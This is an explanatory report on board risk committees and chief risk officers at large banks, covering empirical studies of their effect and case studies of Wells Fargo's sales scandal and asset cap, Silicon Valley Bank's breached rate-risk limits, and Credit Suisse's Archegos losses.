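In a study published in final form in 2026, Stulz and colleagues used data from 2003 to 2018 to compare the risk of banks with more than $10 billion in assets before and after each bank created a risk committee. They separated banks that created a committee before 2010, a choice they treat as voluntary, from those that did so in 2010 or later because of the law.

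Banks that acted because of the law showed no significant change in risk. At banks that acted voluntarily, tail risk fell but volatility rose, and shareholder returns were lower. Of these two risk measures, both based on share prices, only tail risk supports the statement in the paper's abstract that voluntary adopters had lower risk.

Banks with voluntary committees had better results when more of the members were experts. Nonperforming loans were lower by 0.25% of the bank's assets when half the members were experts than when none were. That is a large difference, since these loans averaged about 0.5% of assets in 2006 at banks with committees. The Sharpe ratio was also higher. Among banks that the law forced to act, however, more expertise went with higher loan losses as well as higher profits. The definition of expertise was loose enough that a member with an MBA could count, whereas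 Regulation YY requires experience of managing risk.

Boards that choose to create an expert committee probably care more about risk in the first place, and might have had fewer bad loans without it. The results therefore don't establish that a committee works only when the board wants one. This problem affects forced committees much less, and those showed no benefit.

Stulz and colleagues also changed their conclusion about voluntary committees as they revised the study. In the December 2021 draft, they had found no fall in risk in either group.

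| | 2021 draft | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Large banks with a committee in 2006 | 34 of 95 | 24 of 61 |
| Committees counted as voluntary | Created by the end of 2010 | Created before 2010 |
| Tests for members' risk expertise | No | Yes |
| Risk after a voluntary committee | No significant change | Lower tail risk, higher volatility |
| Risk after a compulsory committee | No significant change | No significant change |

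A result that appears only after changes to the sample and definitions may be fragile. The result for compulsory committees appears in both versions and agrees with the study by Balasubramanyan and colleagues. In both versions, large banks with a committee in 2006 were also no safer during the crisis than those without one. In the draft, the shares of the banks with a committee were more volatile.

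### Interviews with committee chairs

If a risk committee changed nothing, it might have been a formality. To find out what these committees do, Stulz and colleagues interviewed 19 risk committee chairs in 2017, including 14 at banks. The interviews averaged more than two hours.

The chairs described risk committees that were more than a formality. All 18 who were asked whom they mainly dealt with named the CRO, and most spoke to the CRO both in person and by phone. None wanted to give the work back to the audit committee. In the draft, one chair recalled that a former chief executive had resisted having a risk committee.

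But the chairs said their committees rarely disagreed with managers about risk policy. Their answers averaged 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. This could mean that managers had dropped bad ideas beforehand, or that the committees were too willing to agree.

The chairs said regulatory matters took up 54% of meeting time on average, much of it spent preparing for inspections or responding to them. This work could make a bank safer if examiners raised the right problems, but it left less time for dangers that no examiner had mentioned. The researchers also used two AI models to assess, from the 14 banks' transcripts, whether chairs thought their committees had enough time for new issues. Among the chairs who addressed the question, the share who thought so was 38% according to one model and 75% according to the other, so this evidence is not very useful.

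Only 19 chairs from a list of 203 companies took part, and chairs have an obvious reason to describe their committees as active. The interviews show that committees can gather information without going through the chief executive, but they cannot show how often a committee stopped a chief executive from doing something.

### What a real effect could still look like

The studies of compulsory committees are evidence against a large, general fall in risk at the banks they cover. But most of those banks are not the ones that worried Congress. Many of the largest banks already had risk committees, so the law did not create a clean test of what would have happened without them. The comparison of banks around $10 billion in assets also covers only banks that would be too small for today's $50 billion threshold.

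The law may also have improved the committees at the comparison banks, which had to meet Regulation YY's requirements too. If those improvements reduced risk as much as the new committees did at other banks, the difference between the two groups would be close to zero even though both had become safer. Some banks may also have reduced risk before the law passed in July 2010 because they expected tougher rules. Balasubramanyan and colleagues leave out the years between the law's passage and each bank's compliance, but this does not account for those earlier changes.

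Opposite effects at different banks can also cancel out in an average. A new committee might persuade a bank that takes too much risk to cut back and give an overly cautious one the confidence to lend more. Congress would have welcomed the first change and might have accepted the second. A less encouraging explanation is that banks created committees without giving them any power. Balasubramanyan and colleagues consider both explanations but cannot tell which is right.

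The most important gap concerns rare disasters. Suppose a committee halves a bank's chance of a disastrous loss, from 1% a year to 0.5%. If researchers follow 14 banks for four years, they have a 57% chance of seeing no disasters without the committees and a 76% chance with them. They would probably see none either way, even though the committees would be extremely valuable. Share prices could reveal the difference sooner, but only if investors understood the danger. Ellul and Yerramilli cite research suggesting that investors neglect unlikely risks until a crisis.

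How researchers choose their samples can make this worse. Balasubramanyan and colleagues dropped banks that failed or were taken over, a common way to keep a sample consistent. But a risk committee's main purpose is to prevent such failures, so a study that leaves out failed banks cannot show whether the committee achieves that purpose.

Other reforms took effect at the same time, including stress tests and limits on banks' trading. Difference-in-differences removes their influence only if they affected both groups equally. Studies of this kind can still detect the effects of large regulatory changes. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, examined 91 bank holding companies after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018. Risk rose at companies with $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, which gained the most relief, relative to those with $10 billion to $50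 billion.

Their study treats the CRO requirement as one of the rules that Congress lifted for the larger group, but Regulation YY still requires banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have both a CRO and a risk committee. Only the smaller group was freed from the committee requirement, yet risk rose at the larger banks. Looser rules on matters such as stress testing and liquidity are therefore a more likely cause than any change to the committee requirement. Risk rose less at banks with higher corporate governance scores. This again compares banks that had chosen their own governance, but it suggests that good oversight may matter more when other rules are weak.

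## Wells Fargo: the sales scandal and the limit on its growth

Wells Fargo, the fourth-largest American bank, had a chief risk officer from 2010 and a board risk committee from 2011, before the Federal Reserve required either. During the same years, branch employees opened large numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for. The executive in charge of the branches resisted scrutiny, and neither the chief risk officer nor the committee overcame her resistance until the press and prosecutors had made the problem public. In 2018 the Fed barred the bank from growing until it repaired its governance, which took more than seven years.

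### Sales goals and unauthorized accounts

Carrie Tolstedt ran the Community Bank, which included the branches, from 2007 to 2016. Her division set goals for how many products, such as checking accounts and credit cards, each region, branch and employee should sell. Managers called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily reports ranked managers, and a campaign called Jump into January raised the targets at the start of each year. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a bonus of $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800.

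Wells Fargo's independent directors published the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) after a law firm conducted 100 interviews for them. The report found that employees who broke the rules mostly blamed pressure to sell, not the bonuses. Some employees opened accounts without asking the customer. Because the bank checked whether customers put money into new accounts, some employees moved a customer's own money into the new account to make it look genuine. Investigators called this simulated funding.

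In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle with the OCC, the Los Angeles city attorney and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In its order, the bureau counted 1,534,280 deposit accounts that employees may have opened and funded without permission. There were also 565,000 credit cards, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017). Consultants identified the accounts by searching the bank's data for suspicious patterns, so some may have been genuine. But their search for deposit accounts covered only May 2011 to July 2015. In August 2017 the total rose to 3.5 million, Woodruff Sawyer reports.

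The accounts earned the bank almost nothing. Customers never put money into many of them, and only 1.7% of these empty accounts incurred fees that the bank did not reverse. Removing every suspect account and card would have lowered the bank's main sales statistic, the average number of products per household, by at most 0.04 in any quarter, from about six. Directors could not have found the problem in the bank's financial results, so they needed someone to tell them about the complaints and dismissals.

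### Warnings from 2002 onwards

The Community Bank set up a task force on sales misconduct in 2002. In 2004 an internal investigator wrote that cases of employees manipulating sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year, and dismissals from 21 to 223. Allegations kept rising, from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013.

Senior managers saw some of these figures and found them reassuring. By 2013 the bank was dismissing about 1% of the Community Bank's employees each year for sales misconduct. John Stumpf, the chairman and chief executive, took this as a sign that nearly everyone else was behaving well. But the 1% included only people the bank had caught, and they were different people each year. Managers mostly responded with more training and dismissals, and left the sales goals in place.

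Papers for the board's audit committee had mentioned sales misconduct since at least 2002, alongside matters such as embezzlement and expense fraud. One of the quarterly reports that covered it ran 50 to 150 pages. The board received a separate list of the bank's main risks, typically 20 to 40, which did not include sales practices until early 2014. By then the *Los Angeles Times* had published articles about misconduct in the city's branches.

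### A chief risk officer who could only persuade

Wells Fargo let each business manage its own risks, an approach its managers summed up as "run it like you own it". Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's risk officer, reported to Tolstedt. She also had a weaker, secondary reporting line, which went to the head of operational risk and moved to the CRO, Michael Loughlin, only in the autumn of 2013. Loughlin could take a concern to the chief executive or the board, but he could not order a business to change.

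Loughlin suspected a problem fairly early. In September 2012 he asked the Community Bank's managers to explain to a committee of senior executives whether its sales goals led to poor-quality sales. He and most of the committee were dissatisfied with the answer. When he then met regional managers on the West Coast, Tolstedt told their leader, Lisa Stevens, to stop talking to him. Loughlin told Stevens that the instruction was "ridiculous". In his performance review for 2013, he wrote that he should have pushed harder.

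The board tried to strengthen the risk unit by supporting $60 million of extra funding for 2014, after the consultancy McKinsey reviewed the bank's risk management. But McKinsey's plan left the risk officers inside the businesses, and nobody in the central unit was responsible for sales practices until 2015.

Loughlin was also too easily reassured. In December 2014 he told Enrique Hernandez, the chair of the risk committee, that sales practices had become a "good story" that the committee probably did not want to hear about. Hernandez replied that the committee did want to hear about it. In February 2015 the risk report to the board rated the danger medium, down from high, and internal auditors told the audit committee that the controls on sales practices were effective.

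### What the risk committee heard

The Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank on 4 May 2015, and the risk committee met on 19 May to discuss the allegations. Regulation YY had applied to large American groups since January, so the law now required the bank to have this committee. Its members had asked how many employees the bank had dismissed for sales misconduct.

A draft of the presentation put dismissals at about 1% of the regional bank's employees in 2013 and 2014. Someone deleted the figure during a call between the Community Bank and the bank's lawyers. The investigators concluded that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, had most likely argued that it was unreliable. The committee instead heard of 230 dismissals from a single investigation. Internal records showed 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. Directors learned from the settlement in September 2016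 that the total since 2011 was about 5,300.

MF Global's directors heard a clear warning and rejected it, whereas Wells Fargo's committee asked a good question and got a misleading answer from the people it was asking about. Loughlin's direct access to the committee did not solve this problem, because he depended on Russ Anderson for much of his information about the branches.

The directors were still slow to act on what they did know. Hernandez came to believe that Tolstedt was deliberately misleading the board. In December 2015 he and Stephen Sanger, the lead independent director, told Stumpf that Tolstedt could no longer run the division effectively. Two months later the board's pay committee accepted Stumpf's recommendation to treat her pay the same way as her colleagues' pay. She stayed in her job until the end of July 2016, 14 months after the misleading presentation.

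The 2017 report is probably more reliable about managers than about directors. The California Assembly pointed out that Sanger and Hernandez both sat on the four-member panel that oversaw it. Sanger told reporters that the board had taken "the appropriate actions with the information it had", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Warren Keeps Pressure on Wells*. Bloxham (2017) complained in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the report largely ignored the board's part in the scandal. The report did say that the board should have centralized the risk function sooner, demanded more detailed plans from managers, and pushed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt.

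### The Federal Reserve's order

On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve announced that Wells Fargo could not grow beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The Fed's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) says that serious problems did not reach the board because the bank lacked an effective company-wide risk framework. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, as long as its average assets over two quarters stayed under the cap.

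The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) cited Regulation YY and required two plans within 60 days. In the first, the board had to explain how it would keep the bank's strategy within the risks it could manage, hold senior managers accountable and get better information. It also had to ensure the risk unit had enough stature, authority and resources. The managers overseeing compliance and operational risk (the risk of losses from failures in systems, processes or staff) needed separate reporting lines to the CRO and the board. The second plan covered how the bank would check that its businesses obeyed the law and how it compensated customers it had harmed.

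Outside experts acceptable to the Fed would then review the work twice. The cap would end once the Fed had accepted the plans, the bank had carried them out, and the first review had satisfied the Fed. The rest of the order would remain in force while the experts checked, in the second review, whether the improvements had lasted.

Every director had to sign the order. The bank also agreed to replace four directors during 2018. Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* explains that the order did not require this. Sanger and two other long-serving directors had already announced their departures in August 2017 (Koren (2017)).

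Michael Gibson, the Fed's head of supervision, sent public letters to Stumpf and Sanger, the board's two former leaders. In *Accountability as Chair of Wells Fargo & Company Board of Directors* (Gibson, 2018), he criticised Stumpf for continuing to support the sales goals and the executives most responsible, and for resisting other directors' attempts to hold those executives accountable. In *Accountability as Lead Independent Director of Wells Fargo & Company Board* (Gibson, 2018), he rejected Sanger's defence. He wrote that Sanger did not appear to have pressed managers for more information and action, even after Sanger knew how serious the problems were. Neither letter imposed a fine or ban.

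### Why a growth cap presses harder than a fine

A fine costs the same whether the bank fixes its problems in one year or seven, and shareholders pay it. The $185 million settlement equaled about three days of Wells Fargo's profit in 2016. A cap on assets costs the bank more the longer it lasts. Suppose a bank with $2 trillion in assets earns 1% a year on them and would grow by 5% a year without a cap. If a cap held its assets at $2 trillion, its annual profit would be about $1 billion lower after one year than it would have been without the cap, and about $8 billion lower after seven.

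| Year under the cap | Assets without the cap | Profit lost that year | Profit lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,100 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 3 | $2,315 billion | $3.2 billion | $6.2 billion |
| 5 | $2,553 billion | $5.5 billion | $16.0 billion |
| 7 | $2,814 billion | $8.1 billion | $31.0 billion |

InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025) reports one estimate of Wells Fargo's lost profit as about $39 billion, more than 200 times the 2016 settlement. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* reports that other large American banks increased their assets by between 18.5% and 141.8% from the end of 2017 to early 2025, while Wells Fargo's barely changed. Any estimate of lost profit depends on how fast the bank would have grown without the cap, and it might have lost customers after the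 scandal anyway. Lost profit also overstates the harm to shareholders, because a bank that isn't growing needs less new equity and can pay out more of what it earns.

Shareholders normally have little reason to care whether a risk unit has enough stature, and may prefer that it doesn't. The cap gave them a reason to press managers to fix the unit, because the bank could not grow until the Fed was satisfied with it. The cap also put pressure on executives by lowering the share price and threatening their jobs. In October 2018, Senator Warren, a Democrat, urged the Fed to keep the cap until the board replaced Tim Sloan, Stumpf's successor (Warren 2018). Sloan left early the next year.

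A cap on total assets is crude, however, because it counts a government bond the same as a risky loan of equal size. This gives the bank a reason to swap safe assets for riskier ones with higher returns. Wells Fargo does not seem to have done this on a large scale, since the riskiness of its assets lagged behind its rivals'. The cap can also hurt borrowers. In April 2020 the Fed had to relax it so that the bank could make more emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

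### Seven years of repairs

The order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for the first outside review, and executives told investors they expected to finish the work that year. The Fed rejected the bank's plans several times. In March 2019, two weeks before he resigned, Sloan told a House committee that the bank had abandoned its decentralized structure and added more than 3,000 risk staff (Sloan, 2019).

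Charles Scharf, an outsider, took over the bank in late 2019, and his team submitted a new plan in 2020. But in September 2021 the OCC fined the bank $250 million for continuing failures, and Warren (2021) put its total penalties in recent years at more than $5 billion. Scharf (2023) told senators that the repairs had been less advanced than he expected when he arrived. By the time he testified, the bank had added close to 10,000 people in risk and control jobs, and in 2022 it spent about $2 billion more on this work than in 2018. All 16 members of its top management committee were new to their roles, and 12 were new to the bank.

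The bank submitted the first outside review in 2024. The Federal Reserve (2025) removed the cap on 3 June 2025, after assessing the bank's governance and risk management itself. Assets reached $2.15 trillion by the end of the year, about 7% more than in June, according to American Banker's *Strong consumer results push Wells Fargo profits higher*. The board gave Scharf a one-time stock award of $30 million in July and raised his pay for 2025 to $40 million (Bloomberg, *Wells Fargo Boosts CEO Pay 28% to $40 Million in Key Year*, 2026).

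The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026, after the second outside review. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reported that this left the bank with no public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years. National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* counted one remaining public enforcement action, probably the bank's formal agreement with the OCC about money laundering, which is not a consent order.

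### The cases against individuals

The OCC brought cases against 11 former executives but none of the outside directors. Stumpf accepted a ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty in January 2020. Loughlin, the CRO, paid $1.25 million. In 2023 Tolstedt accepted a ban and a $17 million penalty. She also pleaded guilty that year to obstructing a bank examination, and a judge sentenced her to probation.

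Russ Anderson and two senior auditors, David Julian and Paul McLinko, fought the charges. In January 2025 the OCC (2025) found that Russ Anderson had failed to credibly challenge the Community Bank's incentive pay from 2013 to 2016. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Issues Notice of Charges Against Five Former Senior Wells Fargo Bank* lists the penalties the OCC first sought, and its later penalties for all three were higher. All three cases were then drastically scaled back.

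| | Sought in January 2020 | Ordered in January 2025 | Final outcome in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russ Anderson, Community Bank risk officer | $5 million and a ban | $10 million and a ban | No penalty; a consent order replaced the ban |
| Julian, chief auditor | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 |
| McLinko, executive audit director | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

The OCC (2025) settled with the auditors in April, while they were appealing, and kept personal orders against both. It settled with Russ Anderson in November (Reg Report, *Former Wells banker wins reprieve from order resulting from sales practice misconduct*, 2025; American Banker, *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*). The agency's leadership had changed since January 2025, so the smaller penalties do not necessarily mean the evidence was weak.

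The bank's directors took far more money from executives than the OCC did. They cancelled or reclaimed more than $180 million in pay, including about $69 million from Stumpf and $66 million from Tolstedt, and dismissed Russ Anderson in 2017. But they did most of this after the settlement had become public. Russ Anderson's case gives risk officers a mixed incentive to confront a powerful boss. She paid no penalty, but she lost her job and spent nearly six years fighting the charges.

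### Whether the cap worked

The argument for the cap is that Wells Fargo had a risk committee, a CRO and criticism from several regulators for years, but gave its risk unit real authority over the businesses only when it could not grow otherwise. When the Fed lifted the cap, Fed governor Michael Barr credited management, the board and "strict supervision". The cap probably contributed to the scale of the spending and the change of leadership.

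The Fed's limit on growth does not deserve credit for ending the sales abuses. Publicity and a modest settlement had already achieved a good deal. Allegations of misconduct fell after the newspaper articles in late 2013, and the bank abolished its sales goals in October 2016, 16 months before the Fed acted. The bank had also begun moving risk officers from its businesses to the central unit, transferring 4,100 in 2016.

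The repairs were slow even under the cap. Nearly two years passed before the bank had a chief executive whose plan the Fed eventually accepted. Citigroup is a rough comparison, because its 2020 orders did not limit its total assets. Regulators fined Citigroup for slow progress four years later, but the OCC also fined Wells Fargo for slow progress more than three years into the cap. Some of the delay may have been useful, since the Fed could reject plans that existed only on paper. With only one capped bank to study, nobody can tell how much the cap sped up or improved the repairs.

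The Wells Fargo case suggests that a severe sanction can make a bank build the risk function that the rules describe. There is much less evidence that the rules restrained executives before the sanction. It is also hard to tell how well the new structure works, because the Fed lifted the cap after assessing the bank's governance, not after seeing the risk unit stop a powerful executive.

A growth cap can keep a badly controlled bank from getting bigger while it makes repairs, as it did at Wells Fargo, but it is little use against a weakness that can destroy a bank in days. Wells Fargo made a profit in every full year under its cap, despite a loss in one quarter of 2020. The OCC used a similar limit on TD Bank's American business in 2024, over money laundering.

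## Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse: failures with the required structure in place

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023, and nine days later Credit Suisse agreed to an emergency sale to UBS. Both had the risk committees that Regulation YY requires. Wishnick reports that SVB's failure cost the US deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion. To secure the sale of Credit Suisse, the Swiss National Bank provided $100 billion in liquidity assistance and the Swiss government agreed to bear up to $9 billion of losses.

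A bank with the required structure can still fail because the CRO's job is vacant, because nobody heeds the risk staff, or because the committee hears about a risk and accepts it. Breached risk limits help distinguish these causes, because once a bank has taken more risk than it said it would, somebody has to decide what to do about it.

### How rising interest rates can ruin a bank

SVB mainly served technology and life sciences companies. Its deposits grew from about $50 billion in 2018 to almost $200 billion in 2021, and more than 90% of them were uninsured. The bank put much of this money into long-term, fixed-rate government bonds and mortgage securities. These were very unlikely to default, but they would lose value if interest rates rose.

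Suppose a bank has 95 in deposits and 5 in equity, and pays 100 for a ten-year bond that yields 1.5% a year. If similar new bonds then yield 4%, the old one is worth about 80, and the loss of 20 is four times the bank's equity. A one-year bond would have lost about 2.4.

The bank can wait ten years to get its 100 back, and if it says it intends to, it can leave the loss out of its accounts. But its depositors can now earn 4% elsewhere. If the bank pays them 4% to stay, it spends 3.8 a year and earns 1.5, and the annual loss uses up its equity in a little over two years. If they leave, it has to sell the bond for 80.

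### A limit that the bank kept breaching

SVB's managers estimated how far a rise in interest rates would reduce the value of the bank's assets minus its liabilities, and the bank had a limit on that fall. It had breached its long-term limits on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's (2023) review, published seven weeks after the bank failed.

More detail came out at a 2026 trial in which the trust that succeeded SVB's parent company tried to recover $1.71 billion in deposits from the FDIC. Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled for the FDIC in August, in an opinion that Legge summarizes in *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust's $1.71B Deposit*. The bank's policy required managers to produce a plan for reducing the risk after the bank breached its limit, but they never did. In the first three quarters of 2021, while the bank was over its limit, they bought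 another $32.7 billion of long-term securities.

In April 2022 SVB dealt with the breach by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money. Deposits that pay no interest become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, because replacing them would cost more. The benefit is larger if the deposits stay longer. In the example above, suppose none of the deposits pay interest and rates rise from 1.5% to 4%.

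| How long the bank assumes deposits will stay | Fall in the value of the bond | Fall in the present value of what it owes | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20.3 | 4.4 | 15.9 |
| 10 years | 20.3 | 17.7 | 2.6 |

If the limit were a loss of 5, adopting the longer assumption would move the bank from a serious breach to compliance, even though it would still own the same bond.

Models sometimes need correcting, and a bank should use good evidence that its depositors are loyal. But depositors had more reason to leave in 2022, since they could earn more elsewhere, and the Federal Reserve called SVB's new assumptions "counterintuitive". Freeman found that the managers' doubts about the model were unfounded and were a pretext for disregarding the risk. SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests from July 2022, and here too managers switched to less conservative assumptions while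 they looked for more funding.

Meanwhile, the bank was removing its hedges, contracts that would have protected it against rising interest rates. Ending them early brought short-term gains but left the securities they had covered unprotected. Freeman put the resulting loss at about $636 million.

Lehman raised its risk limits, and JPMorgan's London trader breached his more than 300 times. There can be a good reason to exceed or change a limit, so a breach alone does not prove that oversight has failed. It matters more whether someone other than the people taking the risk must approve the response. SVB's rules left this unclear. In May 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's regulator wrote to SVB's board that their examiners had found the bank's framework did not specify who should review and approve a plan for correcting a breach. The Federal Reserve published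 the letter after the bank failed.

### Eight months without a chief risk officer

Laura Izurieta stepped down as SVB's CRO in April 2022. According to Fortune (2023), the bank appointed Kim Olson as her permanent successor in January 2023, and it was unclear how SVB had managed its risks in between.

| Date | What SVB did | Was there a CRO? |
|---|---|---|
| January–September 2021 | Bought $32.7 billion of long-term securities while over its limit | Yes |
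| April 2022 | Changed its assumptions about deposits | Izurieta stepped down that month |
| July 2022 | Ended hedges | No |
| December 2022 | Paid $294 million to its parent company | No |

The CRO vacancy cannot explain the purchases, which caused most of the damage. Freeman accepted an estimate that the bank would have avoided at least $4.52 billion of losses if it had kept to prudent limits. A CRO might have opposed the removal of the hedges or the payment to the parent, but only if the CRO had influence.

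SVB's risk committee was responsible for hiring, evaluating and dismissing the CRO, which on paper gave the CRO more protection from the chief executive than Regulation YY requires. But the examiners found that the committee relied heavily on the chief executive to assess the CRO's performance and had not met the CRO in private. They wrote that the risk unit "either lacks or has not effectively used its authority and stature".

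People still dispute whether Izurieta, Silicon Valley Bank's former chief risk officer, did her job. Freeman found that she had "virtually abdicated" her role. According to Claims Journal (2025), her lawyers say that she gave sound advice before she stepped down and that suing her is "outrageous".

Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, more than twice as often as the year before, according to Banking Dive, which cited the company's proxy statement. Regulation YY requires four meetings a year. The committee may have met more often in response to the examiners' criticisms or the bank's worsening position, but the bank still did not reduce its interest-rate risk in time.

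### Whether the directors lacked expertise

The examiners told SVB's board that it lacked members with experience managing risk at a large financial institution. Clifford Rossi, a former risk chief of Citigroup's consumer lending business, made a similar criticism of the risk committee in ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). By this account, directors did not understand the danger well enough to question what managers told them.

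The FDIC argues that SVB's officers and directors knew enough and went ahead anyway. In January 2025 it sued six former officers and 11 former directors, some of whom had served on the risk committee. Its complaint, quoted in The D&O Diary's *FDIC Files Liability Action Against Former SVB Executives* (2025), accuses them of ignoring repeated breaches to raise short-term income and the share price. Freeman, in the other case, found that the finance, risk and compensation committees had known of the continuous breaches and failed to challenge managers effectively. The bank's officers also repeatedly acted against the recommendations of outside advisers it had hired, including BlackRock.

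Both accounts may be partly right. A director needs some expertise to see that a new assumption about deposits is implausible, but not to see that the bank has been over its limit for months and has no plan to get back under it. Lack of expertise therefore better explains the board's failure to stop the model change than its tolerance of the earlier breaches. The Federal Reserve's review also found that managers did not properly alert the board to the bank's liquidity problems until November 2022, so directors could not have knowingly accepted all the risk.

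Other evidence suggests that the board thought growth justified the risks. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and returns to shareholders, and not on any measure of risk. Daniel Beck, the chief financial officer, received his largest cash bonus, about $1.4 million, for 2021, when the bank was buying securities in breach of its limit.

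The payment to the parent company shows that a board's approval can provide little protection. Five officers and ten directors approved the $294 million dividend, according to Banking Dive. Freeman found that its main purpose was to fund the parent's purchase of its own shares, whose price had fallen by about 70% in a year. On the valuation she accepted, the bank had $303 million of equity, less than 1% of its balance sheet. Yet she did not consider the directors grossly negligent, because the dividend resumed a pre-pandemic policy and stayed within the limits of the bank's capital policy.

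SVB's record best supports the explanation that its committees accepted the risk and that a weak risk function made this easier. Wishnick's proposal to give risk committees a safety purpose is meant to address this failure.

### Where the cases stand

The parent's successor argued that the FDIC was using hindsight to second-guess reasonable decisions (Sanneh 2026, *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits*). In closing arguments, it blamed its losses on an "unprecedented" bank run (Law360, *FDIC Says Excessive Risk Dooms SVB's $1.7B Claim*). Depositors did withdraw more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. But Beck conceded at trial that SVB had taken sustained "excessive risks", by its own definition, months before it collapsed (Law360, *Ex-SVB Exec Concedes 'Excessive Risks' As FDIC Trial Opens*). Freeman found that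 the losses predated the run and that the bank would eventually have had to sell the securities even without one.

Her judgment was against the trust, which could appeal, and not against any director or officer. The FDIC chose not to argue at that trial that the misconduct had caused the bank's failure. In October 2025, a different judge refused to dismiss the FDIC's separate suit against the 17 individuals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure* (2025). That suit was still pending at the end of August 2026, according to Stempel's *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse* (2026).

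In February 2026, Freeman ruled that California's business-judgment rule, which protects decisions made in good faith, covers directors but not officers. Under the *Order Granting FDIC's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), ordinary carelessness is enough to make an officer's conduct wrongful. If other courts agree, a CRO will be easier to hold liable for a tolerated breach than the directors who heard about it and did nothing.

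### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager in New York. It made large bets on a few companies' shares through swaps with several banks. Under a typical swap, the bank bought the shares, and Archegos took the gains and losses and gave the bank collateral in case it could not pay. A bank that held $100 million of shares against $10 million of collateral would lose $20 million if the shares fell by 30% before it could sell them and Archegos defaulted.

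Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos defaulted in March 2021. The bank's board appointed four directors to investigate. They hired the law firm Paul, Weiss (2021), which conducted more than 80 interviews.

Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) lists seven Credit Suisse units and committees responsible for monitoring this kind of risk, and quotes the lawyers' conclusion that the Archegos risks "were identified and were conspicuous". But the unit that served hedge funds "systematically ignored" them, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*. The bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos days before Archegos defaulted.

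Both the business and the risk unit let Archegos stay over its limits. The investigators found "a failure to control limit excesses across both lines of defense" (quoted in Moharkan, 2021, *What does Credit Suisse investigation into Archegos fiasco reveal?*). According to Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse's Archegos disaster*, the business worried more about losing the client than about what the client could cost the bank, and the risk unit was not tough enough to overrule it. Two executives ran the business jointly, and each thought the other was in charge.

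Like JPMorgan's London trades, these swaps were a bad bet even for shareholders. Credit Suisse earned less than $20 million from Archegos in 2020.

It is much less clear whether Credit Suisse's directors knew about the danger than whether SVB's did. Wishnick blames the bank's American risk committee for allowing the risk. However, *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article on Risk.net, reports that the trades were on the books of two of the group's London companies. David Mathers, the group's chief financial officer, was also chief executive of both companies and belonged to a management committee that was supposed to pass on important information about risk. American swap rules required a governing body to review quarterly risk reports, but according to the article, nobody outside the bank knew who had been responsible for those reports.

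The record therefore best supports the explanation that Credit Suisse's risk managers had too little power or were unwilling to use what they had. The bank had a CRO throughout, and the public evidence does not establish that a board committee knowingly accepted the breaches.

Credit Suisse dismissed nine people, punished 23 in all and recovered about $70 million in pay. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve fined UBS, Credit Suisse's new owner, $268.5 million and ordered it to improve how the American operations managed the risk of clients defaulting. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Credit Suisse £87 million on the same day. The fines came more than two years after the loss, and most of the cost fell on UBS shareholders who had no part in it. They may deter other banks, but they came too late to put pressure on Credit Suisse's directors.

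Archegos was only one cause of Credit Suisse's collapse. The bank survived for another two years, with further losses and scandals, until its clients lost confidence.

### What supervisors missed

Supervisors, who are supposed to notice when a board tolerates too much risk, tolerated some of the same breaches at SVB. An internal Federal Reserve report for the last quarter of 2021 noted that SVB was over its interest-rate limit (Federal Reserve). Examiners found weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but at first they only gave the bank advice. They did not issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) about this until November 2022, four months before the bank failed.

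By then they had issued many other findings. SVB had 31 open when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, which is part of Bowman's case for issuing fewer, more important ones. Some had little to do with the bank's failure. On one day in October 2022, examiners issued four findings about who could access its computer systems, according to a list published by the Federal Reserve. But the three MRIAs in the May 2022 letter, on the board's effectiveness, the risk-management program and internal audit, concerned weaknesses that were central to the failure.

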